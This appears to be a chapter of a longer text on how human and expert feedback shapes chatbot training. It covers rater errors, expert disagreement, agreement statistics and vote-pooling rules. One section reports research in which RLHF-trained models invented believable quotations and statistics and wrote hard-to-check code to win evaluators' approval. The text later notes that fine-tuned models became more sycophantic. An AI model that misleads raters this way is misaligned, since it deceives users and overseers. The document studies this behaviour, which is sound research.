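*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test of whether tone hides errors. The researchers had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the style. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

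| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found eleven times as many errors as the crowdworkers did in the authoritative answers, but less than twice as many in the cautious ones.

The researchers checked a small sample of about 300 answers across five styles, or roughly 60 per style, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to about six and fourteen errors. The gap for the cautious answers could be due to chance, but the gap for the authoritative ones is too large for that. The researchers also knew what they were testing. They seem to have used the most common verdict from about four crowdworkers for each answer, so an error that only one worker noticed would not have been counted.

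Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but few can have checked much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Asking about accuracy separately from overall quality did not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the facts in an answer don't depend on the question. Their first impression apparently affected their other ratings. Overall scores from a separate group had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did.

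These models are several generations old. Current ones make fewer mistakes that a web search can catch, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier for a rater to see.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If raters reward confident errors, preference training might teach a model to make its errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs.

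The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

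| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained story model invented more believable quotations and statistics, and it stopped contradicting itself within an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on writing tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. The evaluators were making an effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the others.

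For about a year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was the standard evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) then examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the model received fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. Since the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not assess correctness, training could only make the answers sound more correct. In the rerun, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

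Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward increased. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has shown whether people would still accept more wrong answers after the corrected training. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

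The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give the model what it needs, but better evidence about what happens when the judge can't check an answer. According to the critique, Wen said that the reward model's limited information was deliberate and followed earlier work. A reward model that is not given the story is in much the same position as a rater who has never seen the rules on unemployment benefit. The corrected experiment also shows that when a model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, giving the right answer is an effective way to earn reward. For answer A, the danger is greatest on points where the chatbot can't find the right answer and the rater can't check it.

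### Counsellors and lay readers

Advice has no answer key, and the nearest substitute is the judgment of people who give it for a living. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a public forum where therapists reply to strangers. The questions covered 20 topics, including grief. Each had three answers from language models and the therapist's answer that got the most votes on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing who had written it.

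| Author of the answer | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Flagged as advice only a licensed professional should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 8% |
| Therapist | 2.60 | 2.72 | 17% |

The professionals gave their lowest scores to answers written by their colleagues. These answers were informal forum posts from before 2022, so the scores are weak evidence about therapy itself. The forum's votes are the only hint of lay opinion, and the answers voters liked most were the ones the professionals scored lowest. But the professionals didn't rate answers with fewer votes, so the voters may still have picked the best answers on the forum.

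The comments are closer to what the counsellor noticed in answer A. When a professional gave one of Llama's answers a low score, two thirds of the time it was because the answer overgeneralised or made assumptions without enough context. Such an answer can still be warm and specific, the qualities for which Llama scored highest on average.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared lay and expert ratings directly by showing 90 questions from the same forum to 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers above the therapists' for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal, and the therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. Eleven professionals in *Mind Companion* (2026) also preferred the chatbot, giving GPT-5.2's replies an average overall score of 5.30 and human therapists' replies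 3.52.

So lay readers and professionals can agree on which of two answers is better. But Wang, Cheng and colleagues checked every answer for harmful content before anyone rated it, which would have removed some of the flaws therapists are best placed to catch. They also compared chatbots' answers with people's, whereas preference training usually compares two answers by the same chatbot, both fluent and polite.

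Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied differences of that kind in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They then measured soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of what caused the problem or who was in the wrong). Answer A soothes and endorses, while answer B offers sympathy and then another way to approach the decision.

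Both the friend and therapist personas made the replies more soothing than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, and the therapist did the opposite. In a sample of 90 replies, 94 lay adults rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, which is no real difference.

The lay adults also looked for each behaviour, and the researchers compared their majority verdicts with those of two people with clinical training.

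| Behaviour | Lay majority noticed it when both trained raters did | Lay majority agreed that it was absent | Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. These raters had instructions that described endorsement and asked whether it was present, but someone who only picks the better answer gets no such instructions.

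The result is tentative. With 30 cases, the true detection rate could lie between 42% and 75%. Lay raters also said "present" more readily for soothing, which raises the first column and lowers the second, so this tendency may explain part of the contrast. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement. The average lay rating matched the average trained rating about as well (0.41) as the two trained raters matched each other, although averaging reduces noise, which favors the first comparison. Endorsement may be hard for everyone to judge, with training helping somewhat.

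Endorsement includes agreeing with the user's moral judgement of someone else, so the study also touches on moral advice. If the bereaved user wrote that her manager was heartless for refusing her a fourth week off, the chatbot could endorse that judgement or leave room for another explanation. Specialists might be better at noticing which the chatbot did, but clinical training gives them no special authority on whether the manager was heartless. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is sometimes right, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly.

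### Trained writers and general readers

Expert and general readers of fiction can want opposite things. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing, to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Chatbots did the same task from instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, a version of ChatGPT also did it after training on the author's complete works. Then 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

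The study reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread because they compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. The table converts them into the rate at which readers chose the AI passage.

| AI passage | Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a prompt | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| From a prompt | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
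| After training on the author | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| After training on the author | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

In the first row, the direction of training depends on who the raters are. A reward model fitted to the general readers would score the AI passages about 0.3 higher than the human ones, while one fitted to the trained readers would score them about 1.0 lower. After the AI was trained on the authors' books, both groups preferred its passages, though to different degrees.

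The general readers' 57% is a weak average of very different opinions. They agreed with each other about writing quality only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.08), while the trained readers agreed more (0.41). Trained readers may recognise real differences in quality, but they may also have learned the same taste in similar writing programmes. The trained readers had written the human passages too, and although none of them judged their own, they were comparing their colleagues' work with a competitor's.

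Trained readers liked a prompted passage less when detection software more readily identified it as AI-written. Stylistic features such as the density of clichés explained about a sixth of this effect. Training on the author's books removed most of the telltale features, and the penalty disappeared with them. It is unclear whether these readers disliked the clichés themselves or marked passages down because they took the clichés as a sign of machine writing. The prompted chatbots date from 2024, so current ones might do better with either group.

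### Better judgement or different taste

An expert's objection can contain a factual claim, a prediction and a preference, and different evidence bears on each. For example, a benefits adviser's factual claim about unemployment benefit only needs to be checked against the rules.

The grief counsellor's objection implies that many people who want to resign two months after a death feel differently later. Researchers could test this prediction by asking recently bereaved people whether they want to leave their jobs, then asking again after a year. If most had changed their minds, answer A would have a flaw that lay readers missed, but if most still wanted to leave, the counsellor would have been wrong about the typical case, however experienced. None of the counselling studies above included a follow-up. Wang, Cheng and colleagues say that an answer people rate poorly might still have more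 therapeutic value.

Even a correct prediction would not settle what the chatbot should do. The user might prefer to take the risk, and some counsellors would support that choice.

Fiction has no comparable outcome. Sales reflect the opinion of general readers, which is what the trained readers (the MFA graduates) dispute. But the trained readers' complaint about clichés is partly factual, because a phrase is a cliché only if many other writers have used it. Someone who has read less can't tell that from a single 450-word passage. Researchers could test this by having general readers read thirty AI passages and then repeat the comparison. If they came to share the trained readers' dislike, their first verdict was less informed. If they still enjoyed the familiar phrases, the disagreement would be a matter of taste, and there would be no obvious reason to train a chatbot that writes for general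 readers on the trained readers' preferences.

An expert can also explain the objection to lay readers and see whether they change their minds. Discussion settled most of the OpenAI researchers' disagreements about summaries, but people can be persuaded for bad reasons, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were when they accepted invented statistics. A fair test would give lay readers the counsellor's case against answer A and an equally well-written case for it. If the counsellor's case still persuaded more of them, it probably raised something they cared about but had overlooked.

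### Hiring raters who know the subject

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites studies from 2010 and 2021 in which crowdworkers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with experts' ratings. The obvious remedy is to hire specialists, which freelance platforms have made easier.

*CounselBench* recruited its 100 professionals on the platform Upwork, but the researchers had to verify each person's background. They checked licence numbers for 34 of them and relied on professional profiles, employment histories or staff directories for the rest. Wang, Cheng and colleagues decided that they could not reliably verify therapists on public platforms, so they recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts instead. They recruited 150 members of the public within a month, at $10 for about 15 minutes. Finding 23 therapists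 took until January, and their only payment was entry in a draw for a $100 gift card.

Specialists also take longer. The professionals in *CounselBench* spent a median of 82 minutes on 20 answers, or about eight minutes per pair. At an assumed $100 an hour, one comparison would cost about $14, and a data set the size of OpenAI's 65,000 summary comparisons would cost almost $900,000 with one vote per pair. Hosking and colleagues paid a crowdworker £0.30 to score two answers for overall quality, and at that rate the same number of pairs would cost about £20,000. The *CounselBench* professionals also rated six qualities and wrote out their reasons, so just choosing between two answers would be quicker and cheaper.

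High pay does not make up for a lack of knowledge or time. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour at three minutes per task. Even when judging the model's answers from before any preference training, the readers were wrong about 40% of the time on questions with two options.

A developer doesn't need a specialist for every pair. Lay raters can judge whether an answer is clear or cold, and on some of these points they are the better judges. But they can't flag flaws they don't see, so the developer can't rely on them to pick out the pairs that need a specialist. The developer can instead send specialists a random sample. Suppose grief counsellors rejudge 200 randomly chosen pairs about bereavement, at a cost of about $2,800, and reverse the lay verdict in 30% of them. The developer then knows, to within about six percentage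 points, how often counsellors and lay raters disagree on this topic, and can decide whether to pay for more counsellor ratings.

Different flaws also take different specialists to spot, so checking one short answer properly could require two. The counsellor who questions answer A's advice to trust her heart may know nothing about unemployment benefit, and a benefits adviser may see nothing wrong with the advice about grief.

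## When experts disagree about what a good answer is

The specialists a developer hires may disagree. One grief counsellor might mark answer A down for encouraging the bereaved user to resign, while another praises it for respecting her decision. To judge how serious such disagreement is, researchers estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the answers and how much from the raters.

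### Two measures of agreement

Suppose two counsellors rate answers A and B from 1 to 5, along with a third answer, C, that suggests going part-time.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First counsellor | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Second counsellor | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Both put B first, but the second counsellor is always two points stricter. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

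ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest).

V_raters is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is the remaining variance. Here the variance between answers is 0.33, V_raters is 2 and V_rest is 0, so the ICC is 0.33/2.33 = 0.14. If all raters were equally strict, the ICC would be 1.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement about each answer with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

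α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected.

If disagreement means the squared difference between two ratings, the counsellors' disagreement on each answer is 2² = 4. Two ratings drawn at random from all six have an average squared difference of 2.93. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.93 = −0.36.

A negative alpha means that two ratings of the same answer differ more than two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. This can happen when raters rank answers in opposite orders. If the second counsellor had given 5, 4 and 5, both alpha and the ICC would be negative. But as the table shows, a large enough difference in strictness also makes alpha negative, even when the raters rank the answers identically.

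This matters because preference training mostly uses comparisons, which a rater's strictness doesn't affect. Both counsellors would pick B over A. Both statistics also fall when the answers are about equally good, because small differences between raters then make up most of the variance.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists agree about chatbots' answers to people with mental health problems. The Stanford-led team wrote 90 messages that varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, for a total of 360 answers.

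Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The rubric described each point on each scale. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of all three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
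| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

An ICC below 0.40 is commonly considered poor, and every ICC for a single psychiatrist is below that. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises most of the ICCs to fair, but none to good.

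Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. In their detailed figures, however, answers about hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation between raters (0.602 points) than answers about suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). Answers about ADHD had the lowest, at 0.461. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. It is more worrying that the psychiatrists agreed no more closely on topics where a bad answer could lead to a death.

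The psychiatrists differed in consistent ways. Psychiatrist A gave higher marks than psychiatrist C in 52% of cases and lower marks in 15%. Their marks differed most on boundaries, which covers whether an answer makes the chatbot's limits clear and sends the user to a professional when necessary. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this quality, including 96% of those A gave a 4.

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different approach:

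- A looked first for danger: "could this hurt someone?" An answer that avoided active harm generally passed, even if it did little good.
- B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe answer could fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat.
- C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. For that reason, C wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

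On boundaries, psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training or discussion would not make the psychiatrists agree. They also worry that longer calibration would measure conformity instead of independent judgement.

The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists hold different views, but the low agreement statistics also have other causes. The negative alpha for boundaries looks like the example of the strict counsellor, because the ICC for the same ratings is slightly positive. Jafari and colleagues read the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, which would imply reversed rankings. C gave nearly everything a 2, so C's ratings contain little information about which answers set better boundaries.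 If C had compared pairs of answers, C might often have chosen the same one as A.

The rubric probably added to the gap. For a 4, it required a "clear role statement" and, where needed, a recommendation of professional care. It described a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but sends the user to a doctor fits neither description. It could get a 4 from A for the referral and a 2 from C for the missing disclaimer. Two separate questions would have shown that they agreed about what the answer contained but disagreed about how much the disclaimer mattered.

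In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high averages for severity (4.73) and likelihood (4.78) mean that C saw the least potential for harm. However, Jafari and colleagues describe C as seeing the most, based on those same averages.

The study had one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't separate the effect of a philosophy from one person's marking habits. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so it also can't show how much of the disagreement came from unstable judgements or non-attitudes. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat the study with more experts.

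### Why Spring Health's clinicians agreed

A much more encouraging figure comes from work on VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated simulated conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing the user. The alpha for agreement between the clinicians was 0.77, above the 0.70 the researchers had set as the minimum for reliable agreement.

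| | Psychiatrists' study | VERA-MH validation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company, three per conversation |
| Items | 360 single answers on ten kinds of risk | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, all testing the response to suicide risk |
| Judgement | A mark from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | One of four categories on five aspects of safety |
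| Alpha over all judgements | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The fair comparison is between the two alphas in the last row. Comparing 0.77 with an ICC of 0.087 would mix two different statistics, and would also compare a result for a single quality with a pooled one. The gap between the alphas isn't explained by the fact that only the psychiatrists' alpha counts how far apart two categories are, because a version of VERA-MH's alpha that also counts distance was much the same.

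The clinicians' rating form probably explains more. It had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a 24-hour crisis line, and the answers determined the category. In an earlier round, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians agreed with each other on only 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the aspect. In the later study, two clinicians gave the same category 83% of the time. In *VERA-MH* (2026), the developers attribute the improvement to narrower questions and a flow structure that leads the rater from one question to the next. The conversations and clinicians had also changed, so the form may not explain all of the improvement.

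The conversations also seem to have varied more than the psychiatrists' answers. The clinicians rated 31% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice, 34% as suboptimal and 24% as having high potential for harm, while 12% involved no sign of risk. Clinicians can agree more easily when some chatbots ask directly about suicidal thoughts and others never do.

More important, the VERA-MH rubric had already settled some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. Under the rubric, a chatbot that fails to remind the user it is an AI is suboptimal, which is close to C's position. A clinician who agrees with psychiatrist A would still have to mark that chatbot down. So the 0.77 shows that clinicians can apply the same rules to the same conversation, not that they would have chosen those rules. Counsellors could reach similar agreement about the bereaved user if a rubric stated that a good answer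 never endorses an irreversible step within a year of a death, even if some of them rejected that principle.

The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, a mental health company that developed VERA-MH, and rated the conversations as part of their jobs. Every author of the study also worked there and held equity in the company. Spring Health benefits if people trust its test, and its staff may share habits and risk guidelines that make their ratings agree more, as Bentley and colleagues acknowledge. The company has published the conversations, ratings and code, so outside clinicians can repeat the study.

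When two clinicians still disagreed, most often one rated the conversation as best practice and the other as having high potential for harm, because a single item on the form could move a conversation from one category to the other. AI judges using the same form agreed well with the clinicians' majority (alpha 0.77 to 0.82), but missed 15% to 23% of the conversations that the majority had marked as having high potential for harm.

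### How pooling turns votes into a ranking

If the counsellors still disagree after the developer has clarified the questions, training has to combine their preferences. Suppose 55% rank the answers A, B, C, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and raters compare every pair equally often.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
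| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. The best fit scores B 0.53 above A and A 0.99 above C, so it predicts that 63% prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

This happens because, at the lowest loss, each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. B's actual rates are 45% and 100%, and its predicted rates are 63% and 82%, so both total 145%. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted total, so the highest score must go to the answer with the highest average win rate, which is B because it beats C every time.

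If the developer removes C, only the 55–45 vote between A and B remains, and A scores higher. With β = 0.1 and the reference model from earlier examples, which gives A 30% of the time, the best policy then gives A 76% of the time. With C in the comparisons, it gives A about 0.2% of the time, even if the chatbot would hardly ever suggest going part-time. The counsellors' preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from which answers the developer had them compare.

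*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result for hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate over all alternatives. This is the Borda count, a voting rule usually applied by awarding points for each place in a voter's ranking.

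The Borda count may get this case right, since 45% of counsellors rank A last and none rank B last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the rule as favouring consensus options and smoothing over sharp disagreement, which many people would want from a chatbot talking to someone in grief. But developers who fit a reward model seldom choose the Borda count deliberately, and its result depends on alternatives like C that they may have sampled by accident.

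The rule also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have rich parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Preference training then removes the information, which saves most users a moment's reading but may prevent a few low-income students from going to college. A score based on average benefit would keep the information. But comparisons don't record the size of a benefit, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds the same obstacle even when each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

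Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 55% who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 45%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 55%. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but an organised group that rates a chatbot's answers about abortion might.

A developer can choose a different voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback corresponds to a rule called maximal lotteries. In this example it would always give A, because a majority prefers A to every other answer, which makes A the Condorcet winner as defined in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). This follows the majority but gives 45% of counsellors the answer they like least. Reweighting the comparisons in the ordinary loss can also make the ranking follow majorities, according to work cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). *Enforcing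 Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a related reweighting that stops near-copies of an answer from changing the result. It wouldn't remove C's influence here, since C is not a copy of A or B.

It is less certain how closely real reward models follow the Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* also cites a 2025 proof that ordinary RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison, as is common. But a neural network generalises between similar pairs, so the labels on those pairs may act like many votes on warm answers against practical ones. A reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can do worse, ranking an answer above one that every rater prefers, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

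### Lay raters who want different things

Ordinary raters disagree often enough for the choice of rule for combining their votes to matter. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two data sets that had previously been released with only combined labels. Raters preferred different answers, and at least one rater had a strong preference, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

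The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed likely causes, often more than one for each.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

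Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences and not mistakes by raters, but their evidence is suggestive at best. They inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Many pairs of answers differ in length even when length isn't the reason raters disagreed. Some raters may also have chosen the longer answer out of haste, which is impossible to distinguish from a real preference using the texts alone. Zhang and colleagues also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa just under 0.6).

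*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings to the people who gave them. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 chatbots, often about their values or something controversial. Participants rated up to four replies to their first message, with no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

Among people chosen to represent the US population, even the favourite chatbot would be the top choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others. People disagreed partly because they asked about different things, but they still disagreed when they asked the same question. In one cluster of near-identical messages, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

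Who does the rating also affects who likes the result. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting groups of 100 people choose one chatbot for everybody. When only men chose, the other participants tended to be less satisfied. When only white participants chose, average satisfaction rose but non-white participants were worse off, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the harm. The chatbots date from 2023 and had instructions to write no more than 50 words, so the particular rankings are out of date.

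### What to do with a split verdict

The most common approach is to have several raters vote and train on the majority label, which works well against careless errors. But if 55% of counsellors prefer answer A to answer B, a panel of three picks B 43% of the time, while a very large panel almost always picks A. The reward model then learns from a label that makes a close vote look unanimous. Training on every vote separately keeps the 55–45 split, but doesn't show whether people feel strongly on both sides or hardly care. Zhang and colleagues tried to find the pairs that had divided people by using the gap between the scores a reward model gave the two answers. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance, whether they had trained on majority labels or on all the votes.

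Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because some people love it and others hate it, while B has 0.8 and 0.3. The model predicts that 55% prefer A. A cautious developer could score each answer by its mean minus one standard deviation, which gives −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so training would favour B.

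They tested a cautious score of this kind on Anthropic's 2022 dialogues, after combining the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. The best cautious version made this error for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

The spread is hard to learn because a 55–45 vote between A and B could come from divided opinion or from two answers that everyone finds about equally good, and only comparisons with other answers can distinguish the two cases. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the better distributional models gave a divided pair a higher disagreement score than an agreed pair 58% to 65% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Even when the estimate is right, caution penalises any answer that a minority dislikes, including a correct statement about vaccines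 or an honest reply to someone who wanted flattery.

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each school of thought. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their approach before they start rating, so that the developer can keep each group's ratings separate. A crisis line could then use ratings from clinicians whose approach suits its callers. Training separate models multiplies the cost of expert ratings, and the developer has to decide which schools deserve a model and whether patients and carers should have one too. A general-purpose chatbot also needs a way to select a model in every conversation, often before it is clear whether the user is in danger.

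Personalisation lets users make that choice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 530 of the original PRISM participants, two years after their first ratings. One model was trained with DPO on everyone's ratings together. Another also learned a short code for each participant, which it processed before their message. Each participant compared the first replies of four models without knowing which was which.

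| Model | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on the participant's own ratings and everyone else's | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Original model with a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people, and personalising the model to each individual added little. After a full conversation, participants rated the personalised model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small difference, since 92% of participants said their 2023 description of a good AI still held. But each participant had rated only about 46 replies, and the models had 8 billion parameters, so a company with a larger model and years of a user's ratings might do better.

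Both fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic than the others, and participants tended to like that. A personalised chatbot could learn that the bereaved user enjoys agreement and always give her answer A. That might be a reasonable response to her taste in tone, but it would not help resolve the counsellors' dispute about whether people in her position should wait, because her ratings of earlier replies contain no evidence on that question.

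The chatbot could instead tell her that some counsellors advise waiting after a death and others would support her decision, and explain what each side would want her to consider. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for such answers. Coverage is the share of defensible views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that are defensible. If counsellors regard four views as defensible and the answer presents three views, two of which are among those four, its coverage is 50% and its validity is 67%.

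Someone still has to draw up the list, so experts end up disagreeing about which views to include instead of which answer is best. She also may not want to read a survey of professional opinion two months after her mother's death. Asking about her savings might help her more, but automatic evaluation may discourage chatbots from asking questions. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of an unclear request, and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant.

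A chatbot can't present both sides of some decisions. It either reminds a suicidal user that it is an AI or doesn't, so a single reply can't satisfy both psychiatrist A and psychiatrist C. Jafari and colleagues ask developers to disclose which experts' views a system follows and to acknowledge that other views exist. They also suggest treating expert disagreement as a reason to have a person review such conversations.

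## Replacing overall preference with written criteria, critiques and AI judges

The counsellors who disagree about whether answer A or B is better could still agree that B mentions money and A doesn't. Several training methods rely on such agreement by dividing "Which answer is better?" into narrower questions that a person or a model can answer more reliably, then combining the results into a reward.

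Suppose a developer writes a rubric of five weighted criteria for the bereaved user's question. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all five. One counsellor thinks a chatbot should support the user's own choice, and another wants it to slow her decision down.

| Criterion | A | B | Supportive counsellor's weight | Cautious counsellor's weight |
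|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges her mother's death | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Offers more than one sentence of comfort | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| Raises what she would live on | No | Yes | 1 | 3 |
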